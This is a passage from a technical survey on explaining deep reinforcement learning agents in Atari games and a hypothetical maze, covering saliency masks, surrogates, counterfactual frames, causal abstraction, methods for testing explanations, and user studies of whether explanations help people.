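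On nine of ten driving maps, the agent earned more reward when it saw only the masked image. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the masks capture the information relevant to the task. But unless the differences were due to chance, the agent must have acted differently at some moments, so the mask had hidden something that was influencing its ordinary decisions, probably for the worse. Someone who wants to know why the unmasked agent drove badly needs to see what the mask hid.

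Masks were also scored by how much of the "true" task-relevant area they covered and how much background they removed. People marked the true area by hand, as the white edge line and the yellow dashed line. These scores measure whether the agent uses what a person thinks it should. If an agent steers by the lake beside the road, an accurate mask would score badly.

To keep the action the same, the visible region only has to be *sufficient* for that action. Suppose the maze screen shows a red light when the shield is off, and the agent turns back if either a guard is near or the light is on. When both are present, the smallest sufficient mask keeps only the one that takes up fewer pixels, so the explanation omits the other cause.

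*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that prevents this. Its method, VisionMask, produces one mask for each possible action. The region inside the chosen action's mask should lead the agent to the same action, and the rest of the image, shown alone, should leave it with no preference between actions. In the either-fact maze, the mask must cover both the guard and the light, because either one left outside would still trigger the turn. Further terms keep the masks small and smooth.

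Zuo and colleagues tested how often the agent took its original action when it saw only the masked image. RISE, one of the methods they compared, scores regions by covering the image with many random masks.

| Game | VisionMask | RISE | LIME | Blurring | F1 score, VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 90.8% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 16.9% | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 90.6% | 90.3% | 88.1% | 27.4% | 0.51 |
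| Seaquest | 95.3% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 44.6% | 0.47 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 97.7% | 92.6% | 84.5% | 46.2% | 0.77 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall after averaging each over the actions, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. It is far lower than the plain percentage, which suggests that the masks reproduce common actions well and some rare ones poorly. The comparison also favours VisionMask, because its training directly rewards passing this test, while Greydanus and colleagues designed their maps for people to look at, not to be multiplied into the image.

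In a different test, Zuo and colleagues deleted the highlighted region. A Mario agent was moving left, and the mask covered two Piranha Plants on top of the pipes. When the researchers replaced those pixels with a constant value, the agent jumped right. In Seaquest, the agent stopped firing when they removed a shark. These are but-for tests on whole regions, and they come much closer to a usable explanation than a heat map does. However, Zuo and colleagues found that the agents were sensitive to the replacement value and chose a different constant for each game, so the new action may partly be a reaction to the replacement pixels.

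Maps and masks supply a place, and a person looking at the picture supplies the words "Piranha Plant". That step can go wrong. A highlighted plant could matter because of its position, its colour or its movement, and the map looks the same in each case. (Researchers have found that many of the stories people tell about saliency maps are untested, and some are false.)

These methods can hardly show that an action was caused by something being absent. If the game draws a ring around the agent only when its shield is on, then when the shield is off there are no pixels for a mask to keep, and blurring the empty floor changes little. The map would highlight only the guard, even though the action depended just as much on the missing ring. People already tend to overlook absences, and a saliency map doesn't help them notice one.

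### From places to objects

A simple improvement is to change whole objects. Saulières describes a method by Iyer and colleagues that finds the objects in a frame and covers them one at a time. When a Ms Pac-Man agent moved right, the important objects were Ms Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. The spare-life icon had no effect. This gives a list of named objects, which an explainer can narrow by contrast like any other list of causes.

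One can also keep the pixels' saliency scores and add them up by object. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents at different stages of training. The researcher first chooses the objects, such as the paddle and the ball, and labels their pixels. The program then adds up the scores within each object and averages each object's totals over a set of frames.

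Adding up the saliency scores of an object's pixels favours large objects. If a wall has 400 pixels that score 0.01 each and a guard has 64 that score 0.05, the wall's total is 4 and the guard's is 3.2, although each of the guard's pixels matters five times as much. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that saliency is sensitive to size and colour. They compare profiles across conditions and training stages on the same frames, so any change in the profile must come from a change in the network. They also require every labelled object to be present in every frame, with no overlaps. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes every moment when the agent might have gone on because no guard was there.

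A more ambitious approach is to train an interpretable surrogate model to imitate the agent. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) convert the pixels into a description closer to what a person perceives, and train the surrogate to imitate the agent from that description. They report that it accurately approximated the agent's decisions on a suite of Atari games. Saulières groups this work with 16 others that use decision trees as surrogates. The tree gives the explainer named variables and a short list of tests, as in the previous section.

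The surrogate can go wrong in two places, the first of which is the conversion from pixels to a description. Suppose the maze agent follows its rule perfectly, but the program that looks for guards misses 5% of them. The agent turns back in 9% of steps, so a surrogate that follows the same rule disagrees with it in 5% of those, or 0.45% of all steps. The surrogate is 99.55% accurate, but it can't explain one in twenty of the times the agent turns back, because the description contains no guard.

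The second is the choice of what to describe, where a surrogate can be very accurate and still give a completely wrong explanation. The hint pixels encode the actions of a strong player, which depend on the ball and the paddle. A surrogate fitted to one of the hint-pixel agents using the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks could therefore predict the agent very well and explain every move by the ball's position, even though the agent was using the hints at the top of the screen. No test on those positions would reveal the error, because they don't include the hint pixels.

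OCAtari, a set of environments that Delfosse and colleagues released in 2023, can read the positions of objects in Atari games from the console's memory, so researchers don't have to detect them from the image. This removes most detection errors. It also lets researchers train an agent directly on the objects, so that the but-for test applies to the agent's own inputs. But that agent may have learned something different from one trained on pixels. Software other than Atari games seldom has a small memory in which someone has worked out where everything is stored.

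A *concept-bottleneck* agent takes pixels as input but chooses its actions using only a few named values. In the maze, one part of the network would turn the image into estimates of "guard near" and "shield off", and the part that picks the action would receive only these two numbers. An explainer can change either one by hand and see what the agent does. Someone has to label enough frames to teach the network the concepts, and the values can still carry information that their names don't describe. If the guard estimate is usually 0.97 for guards on the left and 0.91 for guards on the right, the action part can use the difference to infer which side the guard is on. Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 prevents this but may reduce performance somewhat.

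Building the explanation into the agent has general drawbacks. Zuo and colleagues note that retraining an existing agent takes a lot of resources and can change how well it plays, and that policies with a special readable form usually do worse than ordinary networks.

### Generating a frame in which the agent acts differently

Another image is a natural answer to a contrastive question about an image. If someone asks why the agent moved right rather than left, the explainer shows a similar frame in which the agent would have moved left. The viewer compares the two frames and picks out the difference.

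Three of the five works on counterfactual states that Saulières lists generate such frames with *generative adversarial networks*. In this technique, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The version by Olson and colleagues (2021) works roughly as follows:

1. Record many frames together with the agent's action probabilities.
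2. Train an encoder to compress each frame while leaving out whatever relates to the choice of action. A second network tries to recover the action probabilities from the compressed version, which exposes anything the encoder failed to remove.
3. Train a generator to rebuild the frame from the compressed version plus the action probabilities.
4. To explain a decision, compress the frame, replace the probabilities with ones that favour the foil, and generate a new frame.

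Huber and colleagues (2023) later developed GANterfactual-RL, which needs only recorded data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes how it sorts the recorded frames by the action the agent took and learns to translate a frame from one group to another, much as other programs turn a photograph of a summer landscape into a winter one.

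Saulières reproduces a comparison of the two methods on Ms Pac-Man. The agent moved right, and the question was what would have made it move left. Ms Pac-Man is missing from the frame produced by Olson and colleagues' method, so a player could not learn the answer from it. In the frame from GANterfactual-RL, she is partly visible and safe in the left part of the maze. GANterfactual-RL's developers chose this single example, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

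Gajcin and colleagues measured plausibility in a task with named variables. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to an agent that moves rental bikes between five stations and observes 38 features, then checked whether the explanations met simple constraints, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. The adapted method met the constraints in 82% of cases. Three versions of another method, RACCER, met them every time, because RACCER searches for states that the agent can reach by taking actions. RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds for each explanation. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, but it first needed more than half a day of training. An image can be impossible in far more ways than a set of 38 features can, so we can't use the 82% figure to predict the result in Ms Pac-Man.

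A believable frame may still mislead people about causes. The generator learns what frames look like when the agent takes the other action, including features that only tend to accompany that action. If guards in the maze mostly stand in dark corridors, frames in which the agent goes on are mostly bright. A generated frame might remove the guard *and* brighten the corridor, and a viewer could conclude that the agent avoids dark corridors. Halpern's minimality condition rules out such extra changes. The generator doesn't apply this condition, but the explainer can, by undoing the changes one at a time and running the policy after each. These runs also show whether the agent would take the other action in the generated frame.

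The data also affect which of several true causes the viewer sees. The maze agent would go on if the guard were removed or the shield were switched on. Most frames where it goes on show no guard and no shield, so a generator that imitates typical frames will usually remove the guard. This happens to match the earlier advice to name the rarer of two facts when the agent needs both, but only if the recorded games resemble the ones the viewer plays.

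### Finding variables inside the network

The network computes intermediate values as it turns pixels into an action. Some of these may already correspond to something like "guard near", in which case the explainer could use the agent's own variables instead of a list imposed from outside.

Early work mapped these internal values without changing them. Saulières describes how Zahavy and colleagues (2016) recorded the internal activity of an Atari agent, placed similar states close together on a flat map, and looked at what the states in each cluster had in common. They concluded that the network had grouped the game's states in a hierarchy. Greydanus and colleagues object that such clusters mean little to anyone without a background in machine learning.

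In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They broke the activity of one layer of its network into a small number of features and traced how much each one contributed to the agent's estimate of its future reward. Saulières counts this among the gradient-based saliency methods. Some features responded to recognisable things, such as the coin and hazards. When the researchers edited the network to remove particular features, the agent became worse at avoiding the corresponding hazards. That edit is an intervention on an internal variable, so it supports a causal claim, which a map of clusters can't do. They also found fewer interpretable features in agents that had trained on fewer levels, so the method may work least well for agents with narrow experience.

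Internal variables can also hold information that no single frame shows, such as a ball's speed. Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agents' memory values by 1% and measured the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, though they caution that the agents might be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test shows when memory matters, but not whether the effect comes from the ball's speed or something else in memory.

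To look for one particular fact, researchers often use a *probe*, a small model that tries to read the fact from the network's internal values. If $h$ is the list of values in some layer, a simple probe for the guard is

$$P(G = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled frames. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. An agent that ignored guards completely might still carry a trace of them through several layers, simply because they are in the picture.

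A probe can also detect the agent's decision instead of a cause of that decision. Suppose some internal value is 1 exactly when the maze agent is about to turn back, and this value matches the presence of a guard in 99% of steps. A probe that used only this value would nearly always be right about guards, even though it had only detected the decision to turn back.

*Causal abstraction* tests the stronger claim that a small, readable causal model describes what the network computes. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and co-authors developed it for neural networks, at first ones that process language. The researcher proposes a small model, such as $A = G \times N$, and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The small model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable in the model always has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

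The usual intervention copies internal values from one run to another. Take two frames, a *base* and a *source*. Run the network on the source and record the part that supposedly represents the guard. Then run it on the base, but replace that part with the recorded values. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $h_G$ the part matched to the guard, and $M$ the small model, the two should agree:

$$\mathcal{N}\big[h_G \leftarrow h_G(\text{source})\big](\text{base}) = M\big[G \leftarrow G(\text{source})\big](\text{base})$$

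A good pair of frames for the maze agent is one in which it goes on both times, for different reasons.

| | Guard near | Shield off | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base frame | No | Yes | Goes on |
| Source frame | Yes | No | Goes on |
| Base, with the guard value from the source | Yes | Yes | Should turn back |

If the network turns back after the swap, that is strong evidence that the copied part represents the guard, since neither frame alone would have produced that action. If the part instead represents the decision to turn back, the swap copies "go on" from the source and the agent goes on, which reveals the mistake that the probe did not detect.

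The result depends heavily on which pairs of frames are swapped. If frames are drawn at random from ordinary play, the mistaken match gives a different result only when the source has a guard (10% of the time) and the two frames differ in whether the shield is off (18% of the time), so it would pass 98.2% of the swaps. An explainer should report the result for pairs where the rival accounts predict different outcomes, not for an average pair.

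The method has other limits. Someone has to propose the small model first. A swap can put the network into an internal state that never arises in play, much as altering a pixel makes an impossible image. The rule for matching variables to parts of the network must also be simple, because a complicated enough rule could itself recognise the guard.

In recent work on agents trained from pixels, Beylier and colleagues also trace neurons back to the screen. They select the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the output, and find the pixels each one depends on. They applied this to four training algorithms in Atari games, to versions of Pong with different rewards, and to a simulated human body with vision and a sense of its own posture. They report that agents trained with different algorithms relied on different objects, and that some of the simulated bodies relied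 too heavily on one of two redundant senses. They say attention profiles alone can't establish that the policy uses a feature, so they combine them with tests of behaviour.

### Who chooses the variables

In all of these methods, a person decides at some point what counts as one thing. Beylier and colleagues define the objects in advance, a concept bottleneck needs labelled concepts, and causal abstraction begins with a proposed model. With saliency maps and generated frames, a person decides later, when they look at the picture and describe what they see.

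The decision determines how many causes there are. For example, if the maze agent ignores guards that face away from it, the same turn by the same network has a different number of causes under each description.

| Variables | What the but-for test finds |
|---|---|
| The 64 pixels of the guard | No single cause, about $4 \times 10^{17}$ sets of 25 |
| Guard near, guard facing the agent, shield off | Three causes |
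| Watching guard near, shield off | Two causes |
| Exposed to a watching guard | One cause |

An explainer can therefore easily satisfy people's preference for one or two causes by giving several causes a single name. The last row has a single root cause only because "exposed" combines the guard and the shield. "Exposed" is true exactly when the agent turns back, so it nearly restates the decision. It also hides the shield's role from a player who could have switched the shield on. An explainer should merge two facts only if the listener won't need to change one without the other.

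Merging too much into one variable can also make its effect ambiguous. An agent might always turn back for a guard ahead of it, but for only 20% of guards behind it. If the two positions are equally common, "a guard was near" leads to a turn 60% of the time, and that figure changes with the mix of positions. "A guard was ahead" has a definite effect. A variable is detailed enough when further detail would no longer change the action. Causal abstraction similarly requires that network states counted as the same value have the same consequences.

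A list of sensible objects may leave out what the agent relies on, as it would for the hint pixels. The explainer can check this by holding every named object fixed and varying the rest of the image, such as the background, the score display or the border. If the action changes, the list is incomplete. Saliency maps don't depend on a list, so they can highlight something nobody thought to include. Once the explainer has found and named a candidate, the best test is to remove that object in the game itself and let the game draw the new frame, so that the agent responds to an image it could have met in play.

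## Checking that a short explanation is true of the agent

People can find a short explanation clear and satisfying even when it is false. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom test their explanations of game-playing agents. Of the 90 papers they reviewed that cited saliency-map methods, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent. All 46 claims in those papers treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence.

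Some of the claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy. It is hard to say what observation would count against that. Others were easy to test, such as Annasamy and Sycara's suspicion that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They added a pellet right beside its usual path, and the agent left it uneaten and carried on as before. Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent is among the 43 claims made without such a test.

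### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form that states which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They applied this to a well-known explanation of how agents play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it. In the fixed form, the explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is true, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

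To shift the wall, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the positions of objects and then draws the frame. Blurring a patch of the screen changes only the picture, but shifting the wall changes the state of the game while keeping the tunnel intact. They warn against a third kind of change, the "fat-hand" intervention, which accidentally alters something else that matters. In the maze, for example, moving the agent to a room without a guard might also change the lighting.

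The highlight didn't follow the tunnel. Shifting the bricks to the left weakened it, and shifting them to the right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore it, and neither did mirroring the whole arrangement. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The test measured only saliency, so the agent might still aim at some tunnels. Finding out would require recording where it sends the ball.

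Atrey and colleagues used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, for their other two tests. Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. For one of the five enemies, distance from the player and saliency had a correlation of −0.28 in a recorded game. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or farther away themselves, the correlation was −0.03, and it was also close to zero for the other four.

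In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, reset it to 0 every few steps, and replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, so the displayed score was a real cause of what the agent did. Few people would guess this, because the number gives no information about where the enemies are. The maps were little help in working out how the agent used the score. Saliency on the score stayed almost the same under all four changes, and changes in object saliency correlated with changes in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27.

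Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but can't establish an explanation without other evidence. In Amidar, for example, the map pointed to the score, which nobody would have thought to include in a list of variables, but it took changing the number to show that it mattered.

### A fully known Atari machine

A method of explanation is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a MOS 6502 microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip is organised. The Atari 2600 uses a cheaper version of the same chip.

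In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the whole Atari console in software so that researchers can apply gradient-based explanation methods to it. They wrote two versions, and both matched a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tried. Researchers can use either version to find which joystick input, memory byte or piece of game code was responsible for a pixel, and then check the answer against the machine's known wiring.

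They demonstrated this on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The game stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is exactly zero, as if the joystick had no effect on the picture. When they let the position vary smoothly between pixels in the gradient calculation, all of the joystick's effect was on the cannon. Working backwards from "move the cannon right", they got +35.7 for pushing the joystick right, −35.7 for pushing it left, and 0 for up and down, which is correct.

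This checks one calculation and doesn't rank explanation methods. Maier and colleagues describe their system as "not yet an XAI [explainable AI] benchmark". They have not scored any of the usual saliency methods on it or used it to study a trained agent. The smoothed gradients are substitutes, because the real machine has no useful gradient at such points.

A perfect model of the console can show whether firing a shot led to a higher score, but not why a neural network chose to fire. To check an explanation of that choice, researchers need an agent whose reasons they already know, such as the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained with hint pixels, or an invented one like the maze agent.

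### Agents that use an unexpected cue

In Pong, a false explanation of an agent can closely fit its ordinary play. The player has to hit the ball past an opponent, and the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a slight delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well by watching either one.

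Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem using a concept-bottleneck agent, which chose its moves with a decision tree whose inputs were named objects and the distances between them. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They think the paddle may have been the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on screen.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary agents trained from pixels. Saliency maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a player who watches the ball and aims past the opponent. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, the agents did no better than random play.

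The agents had also never seen an invisible opponent, so the missing paddle might have confused them in some other way. A second, more informative version of the game keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that with this change, an agent trained with DQN, the method behind the original Atari agents, went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. This is strong evidence that the opponent's movement matters to the agent. Showing that the agent *follows* the opponent's paddle would still require moving that paddle on its own and checking whether the agent's paddle goes the same way.

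Delfosse and colleagues also repaired the concept-bottleneck agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. The retrained agent learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. Any explanation of its moves that cites the position of the opponent's paddle would be false, because the agent never receives that information.

People can be just as wrong about an agent's goal. In the platform game CoinRun, di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents went to the end of the level without collecting it. The explanation "It is going for the coin" would have fitted the agents' behavior on every training level. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that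 agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. These agents scored highly but never completed the level.

### When a game becomes easier

Blüml and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory to produce more than 224 variations, most of which should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They tested agents on 17 games without further training. The table shows some typical scores before and after the change for agents trained with DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

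| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

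They also recruited about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) to each play one of 15 games and then a variation of it. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, fell slightly in one, and fell clearly in the other. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents could not.

Blüml and colleagues take the results as proof that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This conclusion fits Pong and Boxing, where the task stays the same after the game is modified. Kangaroo is less clear, because an agent that has learned to earn points by punching monkeys has nothing to punch once they are gone. The collapse in its performance refutes the explanation that it was trying to reach the joey, but doesn't show that it had misread the screen.

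You also can't tell from a lower score which cause the explainer got wrong, and a single variation can mislead. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the PPO agents scored only 8 when the cars stood still. In another variation, which stopped the cars at the edge, they scored 39, more than in the original game. IMPALA scored 35 in the first variation and 11 in the second.

Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels handled colour changes well, but most still failed when the gameplay changed. Even though an explainer can read such an agent's inputs, the agent may rely on the wrong object.

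Beylier and colleagues used saliency in the way that Atrey and colleagues recommend, as a source of predictions to test. They found that DQN and a variant of it, QR-DQN, gave about 60% of their attention in Breakout to the bricks by the end of training, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C, another training method. If the first two really relied on how the bricks look, changing the colour should hurt them more. To measure this, they used the relative change in average reward $r$:

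$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of −1 means the agent earned nothing in the changed game. Recolouring the bricks brought DQN and QR-DQN close to −1 and left PPO and A2C near 0. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

However, the DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested played no worse when all the bricks turned red. The two groups used different trained agents and different changes of colour, so both results may be right. An explainer should therefore test the particular agent being explained, rather than assume that it shares the weaknesses of others trained by the same method.

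Beylier and colleagues also found agents relying on irrelevant information in a version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward. Agents still gave this ball some of their attention. In test rounds where they could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the useless one, and "It moved there to score" would be a false explanation of those moves.

### What brevity costs in the maze

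In Pong, "because the ball was high" may give the wrong cause. The short explanation of the maze agent gives a real cause but leaves out another. The agent turns back when a guard is near *and* its shield is off, so "it turned back because a guard was near" is true every time it turns back. But a listener who takes this as a general rule, "it turns back when a guard is near", will wrongly expect the agent to turn back even when its shield is on.

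Let $g$ be the share of the time that a guard is near, and $q$ the share of the time that the shield is on. The rule is wrong only when both are true, so

$$\text{error over all steps} = g \times q \qquad \text{error when a guard is near} = q$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $q = 0.1$, the rule matches the policy 99% of the time, like the decision tree with one question, but it is wrong in 10% of encounters with guards. If shields become more common and are on half the time, the rule still matches 95% of the time but is wrong in half of those encounters, even though the agent hasn't changed. The table compares the rule with three others.

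| Rule given to the listener | Wrong overall, shield on 10% | Wrong when a guard is near, shield on 10% | Wrong overall, shield on 50% | Wrong when a guard is near, shield on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never turns back | 9% | 90% | 5% | 50% |
| It turns back when a guard is near | 1% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| It turns back when its shield is off | 81% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| It turns back when a guard is near and its shield is off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

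When the shield is on half the time, the guard rule predicts no better than saying that the agent never turns back. Its accuracy over all steps is still high because guards are rare. If a guard were near only 1% of the time, the rule would match 99.5% of all steps and still be wrong in half of the encounters. A player needs to know how often the rule is wrong in the situations where they will use it.

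The shield rule has the opposite problem. It is useless as a general description but perfect for someone who already knows that a guard is there. So an explanation can be both short and accurate if the explainer knows which situation the listener will face.

The explainer can correct the guard rule by adding a rate, as in "it turns back from about nine guards in ten", or by adding the second cause, as in "it turns back when a guard is near, unless its shield is on". Both corrections are short, but only the second stays true when shields become more common. The player can also learn from it what to change. The explainer can't count on listeners to ask for the second cause, since people tend to be content with one.

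### A procedure for checking

An explainer can check a short explanation in five steps.

1. State the prediction. Write down what the agent should do if the explanation is right, and what it should do if a rival explanation is right. If a Pong agent moved up because the ball was high, it should follow the ball when the ball and the opponent's paddle part ways. If it moved up because of the paddle, it should follow the paddle.
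2. Intervene on the named cause. Take away the guard, or lower the ball, and see whether the action changes. Make the change in the game itself, not in the picture.
3. Hold the rest fixed. Lowering the ball by letting the game run on for a few frames would bring the opponent's paddle down too. For an agent with a memory, use a fresh copy of the run for each test, because earlier tests can affect what it does later.
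4. Try unusual situations. Keep the named cause in place and vary everything else, especially in combinations that seldom occur in play.
5. Report the error with the explanation. Give it for the situations in which the named cause is present, and say how common the other conditions were.

The fourth step shows that the guard rule is incomplete. Whenever the maze agent turns back, removing the guard makes it go on, so the guard passes the second and third steps every time. The explainer discovers that the rule omits the shield only by keeping the guard there and switching the shield on.

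An explainer who can set the game's state needs only one test, but waiting for such a case to turn up in ordinary play is slow. If the shield is on in 10% of encounters and the encounters are independent, the chance that 20 encounters include none with the shield on is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. It takes 29 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the explainer counts all time steps instead, only one in a hundred has both a guard and an active shield, so it takes 299 steps to have the same 95% chance.

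When $n$ independent tests show no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Thirty encounters without an exception are therefore consistent with an error rate of about 10%, which is the guard rule's actual error rate.

### Adding a cause or changing the variables

A failed test shows that something is wrong with the explanation, and the way it failed indicates what to do next.

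| What the tests show | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the named cause changes the action, but the agent doesn't always act this way when the cause is present | The explanation leaves out a condition | Add a second cause |
| Changing the named cause alone does nothing, and neither does changing another one alone, but changing both does | Either cause is enough | Name both |
| Changing the named cause does nothing, but changing something that usually goes with it does | The explanation names the wrong thing | Replace the cause |
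| The agent acts differently in two cases where all the named variables have the same values | The list of variables is incomplete or too coarse | Find new variables |

The first row describes the guard rule. To find the missing condition, the explainer can group the encounters by what the agent did and look for a variable that separates the groups. In the maze, the shield is off in every encounter where the agent turns back and on in every other encounter.

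The second row describes the version of the maze agent that turns back if either fact holds. Changing one fact may not affect what this agent does if the other still holds, so an explainer should test likely causes in pairs before dropping one that seems to have no effect.

In the third row, adding a second cause would not help. Suppose a Pong agent follows only the opponent's paddle. The explanation "The ball was high and so was the opponent's paddle" gives the right cause along with a false one, and the listener can't tell which is which. The explainer should mention only the paddle.

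The last row describes the most serious failure, because no explanation that uses the existing variables can be right in both cases. This assumes that the policy is deterministic and has no memory. If the policy is stochastic, the explainer has to compare how often it chooses each action, and if it has a memory, the explainer has to match its past observations too. Suppose an explainer of the Amidar agent lists only the positions of the player and the enemies. Changing the displayed score can change what the agent does even when all those positions stay the same, and adding a second enemy to the explanation would not account for the change.

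Sometimes a new variable replaces an old one, so the explanation doesn't get longer. For example, "a guard was ahead" might replace "a guard was near". If errors remain after several attempts to fix them, the explainer can limit the claim to the conditions tested, as in "in this maze, where its shield is rarely on, it turns back from about nine guards in ten".

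## Testing whether people are helped

An explanation can be short and true and still leave a person no better at dealing with the agent, so researchers have to give people the explanation and test them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a study with people.

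### What a test can measure

The existing studies ask people for quite different things.

| Task | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | The person can work out what the agent will do in the situations tested | Whether they have the right reason |
| Identify the agent's goal | The person knows what the agent tries to collect or avoid | What triggers a particular action |
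| Choose the better agent for a job | The person can use their knowledge to make a decision | Whether a mistake comes from misunderstanding the agent or the job |
| Rate satisfaction | The person likes the explanation | Whether they learned anything |
| Rate trust | The person is willing to rely on the agent | Whether the agent deserves it |

Prediction is the most direct test for someone watching the maze agent, but a person with a false belief can also predict well. Someone who thinks a Pong agent follows the ball will predict its moves well in ordinary play even if it follows the opponent's paddle, because the ball and paddle move together. The test therefore needs some situations in which the true explanation and its rivals lead to different predictions.

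Trust ratings are the hardest to interpret. An accurate explanation of a bad agent should lower trust, so a higher rating is a good result only if the agent is reliable. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people which of two agents should play for them, and paying them for choosing well.

### Predicting the StarCraft agent

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models on 120 people, with 30 in each of four groups. The first group saw only videos of the agent playing StarCraft II. The second also received "relevant variable" explanations, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations described earlier, which link the action to the agent's goal. The fourth received a more detailed version, with a causal graph that also included the agent's atomic (most basic) actions.

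Each person watched five 15-second clips. People in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, and received a written answer with a diagram. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. People could solve four of these with a causal chain from the earlier clips, with different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0. The maximum score was 16, and always answering "I don't know" would have earned 8.

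| Explanation | Mean score | Abstract causal group's lead | 95% interval for the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | | | |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| None | 8.53 | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |

(The paper's text swaps the last two p-values. The ones here come from its table of comparisons, where the leads also differ slightly from the gaps between the means.)

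The abstract causal explanations helped people more than no explanation or a list of relevant variables. When Madumal and colleagues counted only correct predictions, giving no points for "I don't know", the abstract group averaged 10.90 (68%) and the group without explanations averaged 8.47 (53%). People did slightly worse in the situations that required combining chains.

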